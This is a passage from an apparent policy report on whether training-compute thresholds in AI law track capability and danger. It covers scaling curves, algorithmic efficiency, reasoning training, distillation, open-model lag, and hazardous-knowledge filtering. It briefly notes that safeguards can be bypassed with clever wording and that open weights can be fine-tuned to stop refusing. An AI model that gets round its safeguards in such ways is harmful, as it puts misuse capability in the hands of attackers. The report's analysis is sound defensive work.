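An average model matters less to a regulator than the most capable model that somebody could build with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated something close to this. For each level of pre-training compute, they looked for the score that 98% of models do not exceed. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models themselves, all after post-training. The curve they fitted was an S-shape:

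98th-percentile score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

The score starts near y₀ for small amounts of compute and levels off at y₀ + L for large ones. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, the fitted curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th-percentile score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% |
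| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The researchers chose the 98th percentile rather than the highest score because the highest score depends on luck and on how many people tried, and can reflect cheating. A fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but note that such isolated results can come from leaked test questions, while other developers usually reproduce a real improvement.

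To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods by date, fitted the curves on one period and checked them on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, at most about 4% of newer models scored above the curve, compared with the intended 2%.

This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the later periods lasted only three months each and a curve set far too high would also pass, since no model would ever exceed it. The researchers therefore used a second measure that penalises a curve for being too far above the scores as well as for being below them. On that measure, the S-curve's error on new models was about 20% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Knowing compute clearly helps to predict the upper limit, but the improvement is modest.

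A longer check supports the result. The researchers tested 2,400 open-weight models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. The best scores still fell below the old curves on most benchmarks.

The main exception was mathematics, where newer models repeatedly exceeded the previous period's curve on MATH Level 5. In a separate fit based on parameter count, the limit (the 98th-percentile score) for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this came from additional compute, since developers now train small models on far more tokens. By the rule of thumb, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But post-training also raises scores much more in mathematics than on tests of knowledge, where base models already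 score close to the limit.

Training compute predicts the upper limit of a model's performance better than it predicts the base model's score. Before post-training, a model trained with more compute quite often scored lower than one trained with less, but the best score that anyone achieved by post-training rose with compute much more consistently.

An upper limit on capability suits a threshold because a regulator deciding which models to exempt needs to know whether any model trained with so little compute is likely to reach a given level. If the regulator instead set the threshold where the average model became dangerous, around half the models trained with that amount of compute would be more capable than the average. An upper limit also allows for improvements after release. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its developer's own test score may understate what the model will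 be able to do a year later.

Training compute limits a model's capability much less strictly than the amount of a stored chemical limits a release. A 10-tonne tank can never release 11 tonnes, but two models in a hundred exceed the 98th percentile by definition, and a new method could raise the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the curve describes only the models in their data. If the most skilled developers keep their best small models private, the true limit is higher.

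### Two models on either side of 10^25

The 41-fold spread in efficiency lets us estimate how often a compute threshold would misclassify models. If efficiency follows a log-normal distribution, its logarithm follows a bell curve, whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The base-10 logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so the standard deviation is 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63.

A model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold, has to be 3.3 times as efficient as average to match a model of average efficiency trained on 10^25 FLOP. The logarithm of 3.3 is 0.52, which is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, and about 20% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The smaller model therefore has about a one-in-five chance of being at least as capable as the average model at the threshold, although the legal presumption does not cover it.

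A model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, is less capable than a model of average efficiency trained at the threshold if it is less than a third as efficient. The chance of this is about 22%, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48, or 0.76 standard deviations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of matching the average 10^25 model, 41-fold spread | The same chance, 186-fold spread (hard mathematics) |
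|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10^24 | 6% | 13% |
| 3 × 10^24 | 20% | 28% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 78% | 71% |
| 10^26 | 94% | 87% |

A randomly chosen model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than a randomly chosen model trained on 3 × 10^25 about 13% of the time. A threshold almost never misclassifies a model whose training compute differs from it by a factor of 100. The Commission's lower figure of 10^23 is therefore very unlikely to exclude a model as capable as the average one trained on 10^25.

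A provider whose model is less capable than its compute suggests has a reason to contest the AI Act's presumption. The duty to notify starts at 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission has to find unusually capable models below that threshold by other means.

These percentages are rough. Specialised models and errors in the compute figures widen the measured spread, so the real chance of a mistake could be lower. But the calculation assumes that all developers are equally efficient and that their methods don't improve, and both assumptions make the threshold look better than it is. It also assumes a bell curve for convenience, which affects the smallest percentages in the table most.

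### Models released since March 2025

The regression data stop in March 2025, just as reasoning models were spreading. Mertens and colleagues left out the ten reasoning models in their data, including OpenAI's o1, because these models use a lot of extra compute when they answer, which the researchers could not measure. Adding the ten back did not change the share of variation that compute explained, but it lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier. Ten models from the first months of a new technique are too few and too early to establish how strong that effect has since become.

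Newer data cover only parts of the gap. Zhang and colleagues added models from as late as March 2026, including recent families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but all the added models are open-weight. Their compute figures include only pre-training, while both American statutes also count reinforcement learning.

A fit from November 2026 shows how far one recipe can still pull ahead of the rest. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new model of that name, related average benchmark error to pre-training compute across open base models:

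ln(1 − S) = c − α × ln(C)

S is the average score, so 1 − S is the error. The developers used the fitted α to compare how much each model had gained from its compute, and estimated that their own base model was about eight times as efficient as the next best. At that ratio, a run of 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 10^25 FLOP using the next-best recipe.

The role of training compute is hardest to determine for the largest companies' newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI models released since 2022. Loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because the lines show loss by release date rather than by training compute, they cannot separate the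 effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

All these fits use general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or prediction. None of the tests measures skill at cyberattacks or making weapons, so the spread in dangerous capabilities could be narrower than 41-fold or much wider.

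## How the compute needed for a given capability falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, so a model trained just below a fixed compute threshold is more capable each year. Most estimates put the yearly reduction at a factor of 3 to 60. The reductions come from better pre-training methods and data, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

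### Measuring the fall

To compare models from different years, researchers need a scale that covers all of them. A single test won't do, because one that challenges this year's models gives older models a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the team work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number and a slope:

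score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer then searches for the numbers that best fit all the scores at once. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The researchers then related capability to training compute, C:

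capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises, a developer needs less compute for the same capability. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k from models that share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. Ten times the compute then adds 0.39 to capability.
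2. Keep k fixed, calculate b for every model, and see how fast it rises among the most capable models of their time. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Hold capability constant and solve for compute. The amount needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods and data account for a little over half of that rise, and larger training runs for the rest.

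The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the three Llama generations give different values for k, which is in the denominator of an exponent.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

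The full range is therefore 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that the compute needed did not fall. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the others but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assumed that k stays the same over time, which means a new method saves the same percentage of compute in a small training run as in a very large one.

### Why the estimates differ

An older figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho. It covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that pre-training had become about 22,000 times as efficient, or 2.83-fold a year. Its statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, although some are ahead of others. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too low or much too high, with the true rate perhaps as much as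 nine times slower.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest of the main estimates. For each of several capability levels, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates to estimate the yearly decline. The average decline across levels, weighted by Scher's judgement, is about sixtyfold a year, and the median is sixteenfold. Scher forecast a twentyfold decline for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

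Lines drawn through so few models can give absurd results. At one capability level, Scher's data imply a 30,000-fold fall in a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If developers repeated that improvement every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, whereas Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025 and include gains from post-training. Scher also measured how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Those developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of earlier models. Ho and colleagues (2025) studied frontier models and excluded distilled ones. A regulator needs to know how soon a model below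 the threshold will match one that was above it, and the catch-up rate comes closer to measuring that.

Some of the measured progress also depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models with and without individual improvements from the period and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total was below 100.

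They then compared the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, with an older design called the LSTM, training each at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Its advantage grows with compute because its loss falls with a steeper scaling exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the Transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold. Between those two scales, the gain grows about 170-fold while compute grows about a millionfold, an average exponent of roughly 0.36.

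That extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. The result also depends heavily on the exponent measured for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to train well at large scale. But if the result is roughly right, the savings that older studies attributed to new ideas came partly from using the same few ideas in ever larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the study, reports that the compute needed halved about every 7 months when training runs grew as they did in reality, and about every 13 months when they were held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the gain at that fixed size came from the Transformer.

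These methods help less in smaller training runs. This matters for a compute threshold because a developer trying to reach an old capability with less compute would use a smaller run. Almost every developer has also already switched to the Transformer, so most can't reduce their compute that way again.

In another experiment, better data saved more compute than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with the different combinations. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

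Patel and Han give several reasons why this figure is well below threefold. Their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, their tests were fairly easy, and they did not try synthetic data (text written by another model). They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality.

None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and estimated that, overall, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho called this a best guess that could easily change.

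### From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP

These rates determine how long a model trained with a tenth of the European threshold takes to match one trained at the threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes:

months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(r)

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Months until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 61 |
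| The 2024 study, pre-training only | 3-fold | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 |

A further tenfold fall, to the Commission's lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, would take the same time again. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that first needed 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^23 after about two and a half years.

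These times assume that the rate stays constant and that the methods work equally well in smaller training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt. They also describe typical models, so an unusually efficient developer would need less time.

Comparing two actual models gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. That is 6.4 times less compute, equivalent to a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year. DeepSeek-V3 was also more capable, scoring 133 to GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale. The compute needed to match GPT-4 had therefore fallen by more than a factor of 2.8 a year.

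### Training models to reason

Post-training took about 1% as much compute as pre-training until reasoning models appeared in 2024. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Pre-training has to come first because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to reinforce.

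The early gains from reasoning training were very large. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and the article estimates that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

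The amounts of compute are better known for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. An operation used for reinforcement learning therefore raised this score far more than one used for pre-training, although a legal compute threshold gives it no more weight.

The effect is clearest in GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

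| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute. By Ho and colleagues' equation, closing that gap only by enlarging GPT-4.5 would have taken about 28 times its compute, or around 10^28 FLOP. This estimate is very rough, since the three Llama values of k give multiples from 16 to 106.

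DeepSeek-R1, an even more extreme case, came out a month before GPT-4.5 and scored about the same with roughly a hundredth of the compute. If these estimates are right, GPT-4.5 is above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 is below the European threshold of 10^25. GPT-5, the most capable model on the index when it came out, is between the two thresholds.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had been expected to use more. If GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the newsletter Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reasoning training, which let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In the article's example,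 a company could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning training to match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. But larger models take more time and compute to train this way, and the company did not have enough suitable problems and was under pressure from competitors. So it did as much reasoning training as it could on a smaller model.

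The figure for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Experiments may therefore account for some of the saving in the final run, and no threshold includes the compute they use.

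Post-training could not keep producing such gains with so little extra compute. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, one of the estimates Epoch AI cites, it equals pre-training after eight months. Tripling it then takes much more compute than it did at the start. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

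OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Outsiders can't easily check whether it took more compute, because the largest companies rarely publish compute figures. In May 2026, Epoch AI's data had no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The faster rise comes from a combination of better methods, more training compute and more compute spent on each answer.

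### Compute spent while a model runs

A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers a question. At two operations per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

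Answering any single question takes far less compute than training the model. Pre-training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as 450 million of the longer answers. Users can therefore apply much more reasoning to a few hard problems with a negligible fraction of the compute that a larger training run would need. The developer can't know at release how much reasoning they will use.

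In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that later models may need less training compute for a given capability partly because they use more compute to answer. If so, comparing only training compute would overstate how much the total compute needed for that capability has fallen. Another participant replied that a method that makes this trade possible is still progress, just as the Transformer was.

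Both points are reasonable, but a legal threshold applies only to training compute. If a developer trains a smaller model and lets it reason for longer, training compute falls even if total compute does not. The 60-fold estimate may therefore overstate the fall in the total compute needed for a capability without overstating the fall in training compute.

Tools can raise performance too. OpenAI's o3 scores considerably higher with tools than without them, according to the article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers. Anthropic's Claude Code makes the company's models better at programming by giving them access to files, databases and other software. Developers and users can keep adding such tools for years after a model's training ends.

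### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns at each step from the single token that came next in the text. In distillation, a smaller "student" model also learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient was given". The original text may continue with "morphine", while the teacher also gives high probabilities to "antibiotics" and "oxygen" and almost none to "gravel". The student learns much more from these probabilities than from the single word, so it needs less training to reach the same performance.

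A looser form of distillation trains the student on text that the teacher generates. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can do it with answers from another company's model.

A student model's capability depends on the compute used to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs, and train the student. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers explain that rules based on compute usually count only the student's training. The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

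The teacher's own training is usually the largest of the three amounts. Leaving it out makes the student look far more efficient than it is, because the student's capability depends heavily on the teacher. But adding the full amount to each of a teacher's students would count the same operations repeatedly, and a developer who uses another company's model may not know how much compute went into it.

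DistilBERT is an early example, distilled from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT, and it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. If a regulator counted only DistilBERT's training, the compute needed for nearly the same capability would seem to have fallen by a factor of 33. But producing DistilBERT required both training runs, which together used 3% more compute than BERT's alone.

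The same thing happens with models much larger than BERT, near the legal thresholds. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with help from a much larger model called Behemoth. Epoch AI puts Maverick's own training at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. It puts Behemoth's at more than three times GPT-4's, or over 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is at least 28 times Maverick's. Meta trained the two models partly together, so it is hard to say exactly how much of Behemoth's compute benefited Maverick.

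Anson Ho points out that distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing capability with less compute but does not by itself produce capabilities beyond those of the best teacher model. Somebody usually has to train a large model first, and that model is likely to exceed the threshold. A compute threshold can therefore still cover a new capability when it first appears, even if it misses models that later acquire the capability with less compute.

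Distillation also explains only part of the measured fall. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled and still estimated that the compute needed fell sixfold each year. Some distilled models may have remained in their data, because developers do not always disclose how much of their training data came from other models.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Open-weight models show how soon a frontier capability becomes available to the public. According to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An analysis from October 2025 put the average lag at about three months.

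For skill at cyberattack and defence, the lag is somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives it as six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months. These lags compare the best open and closed models, and people without large computers have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

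Many of the companies that release open models have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with less compute can stay within a few months of the frontier partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly.

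Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148 on the index against GPT-5's 150, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5 and a little over half the European threshold.

That is a faster fall than sixfold a year, and closer to Scher's estimate for models that catch up. But one pair of models can't establish a general rate, particularly when the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If Moonshot used outputs from other models, the comparison also leaves out the compute that went into those outputs.

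### Chlorine since 1982

A tonne of chlorine is as toxic now as it was in 1982, the year of the first Seveso directive. Better valves and alarms can make a release less likely, but they don't change how the gas affects people who breathe it. Reclassifying a substance, as the European Union did with chromium trioxide in 2004, doesn't change the substance itself. The upper-tier quantity of 25 tonnes for chlorine, set in 1996, therefore still represents the same hazard.

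If chlorine had instead become six times as potent each year, about 4 tonnes in 1997 would have been as hazardous as 25 tonnes in 1996. By 1999, about 116 kg, or roughly half a drum, would have been enough.

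## Why the same compute can yield different dangers

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model with more general capability also has more dangerous capability. This seems true on average, at least for knowledge. But a developer can make a model more or less dangerous by choosing its training data, and can limit who can misuse it through safeguards and access restrictions. These choices can leave the training compute almost unchanged.

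### What models know and what they can do

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because a public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, its questions cover related facts, such as components or precursors of that knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, found that language models' scores on the test correlated with their training compute at 0.91 for biology, 0.83 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Models trained with more compute therefore usually contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

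These correlations don't show how much hazardous knowledge a given increase in compute adds, or how much two models near a legal threshold are likely to differ. They also predate the first reasoning models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, warns that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon.

There seems to be no similar dataset for tests of what models can do, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Compiling one would be hard because the companies whose models do best on such tests rarely publish their training compute.

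Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, shows that a model can have strong general capabilities without equally strong dangerous ones. It did well on general benchmarks, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it well behind the best American models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best models reached step 28.5.

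The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests a possible reason. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would have contained plenty of general knowledge and programming but few attacks. If this is right, Anthropic's safeguards also limited what K3 learned. Neither government institute has confirmed this explanation.

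### Removing dangerous material from training data

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

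| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The data cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning. That additional training therefore raised the score far more than the data cuts lowered it.

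The cuts may have had a limited effect partly because they came after K3 had finished pre-training. Hacking also draws on skills that Moonshot wanted to improve. A model that gets better at finding and fixing faults in programs will probably get better at exploiting them, even if its training includes no examples of attacks.

Filtering worked much better in an experiment on biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They trained one model on the full data. For the others, they removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

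Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept the documents that contained fewer than two of them, which were about 92% of the pre-training documents. The second used a small language model to identify which of the remaining documents were really about the unwanted topics. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the blocklist caught. The two-stage filter took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

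The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, but had to correct for a flaw in it. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, they also hid the list of choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each one.

The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models largely resisted this for 10,000 training steps, while attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps.

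These models had the same design and training compute, but very different amounts of hazardous knowledge. They would have fallen on the same side of any compute threshold.

The filtered models still answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may find such a passage itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem but failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

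In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how much compute a filter can offset. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge from models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them.

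When whole documents were removed from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens instead reduced that fraction to a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams, but it did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

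Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, because extra compute improved medical predictions more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones (a lower scaling exponent). If this trend continued, filtering could offset more compute in a model near the legal thresholds than it did in these experiments. But training the largest model took only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, 1/25,000 of the European threshold. Larger models may also be better at working out missing facts from the remaining data.

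The evidence so far suggests that filtering training data can offset a lot of compute when the danger comes from specialised facts, but much less when it comes from a general skill like programming. The comparison is loose because Moonshot filtered at a different stage of training from O'Brien and colleagues, who used much smaller models.

Developers may also have less reason to filter as their training runs grow. Experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that with enough compute, models do best without quality filtering, because filtering leaves them less to learn from. The experiments did not test filters meant to remove dangerous material, but those filters also reduce the amount of data.

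### Safeguards, access and open weights

The same model can present different risks depending on its safeguards and who can use it. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

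When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards redirected questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5 still had its knowledge and skills, but most users could not use them for those topics.

In chemical safety terms, Fable and Mythos are the same hazard. The safeguards on Fable work like the bund around a tank, which limits how far a spill can spread without changing the chemical. The restrictions on who can use Mythos are more like a locked gate. Both can fail, since users can sometimes get around a safeguard with clever wording, and an approved organisation may have a dishonest employee.

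A developer can also specialise a model in the opposite direction. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find unknown software flaws, turn them into attacks, and refuse fewer risky requests. It offers the model for authorised security work. Where a law includes post-training, the extra training counts towards the threshold, but each operation counts the same whether the model is learning hacking or translation.

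Publishing a model's weights removes most of these controls. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can check requests, block users and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and the company cannot recall the copies. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable, anyone with enough hardware would in effect have Mythos.

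Filtering training data leaves gaps in a model's knowledge that remain in the weights, which makes filtering especially useful for open models. Moonshot's other safeguards on K3 provided little protection even before anyone modified the model. UK AISI and CAISI found that these safeguards did not prevent K3 from attempting to develop attacks.

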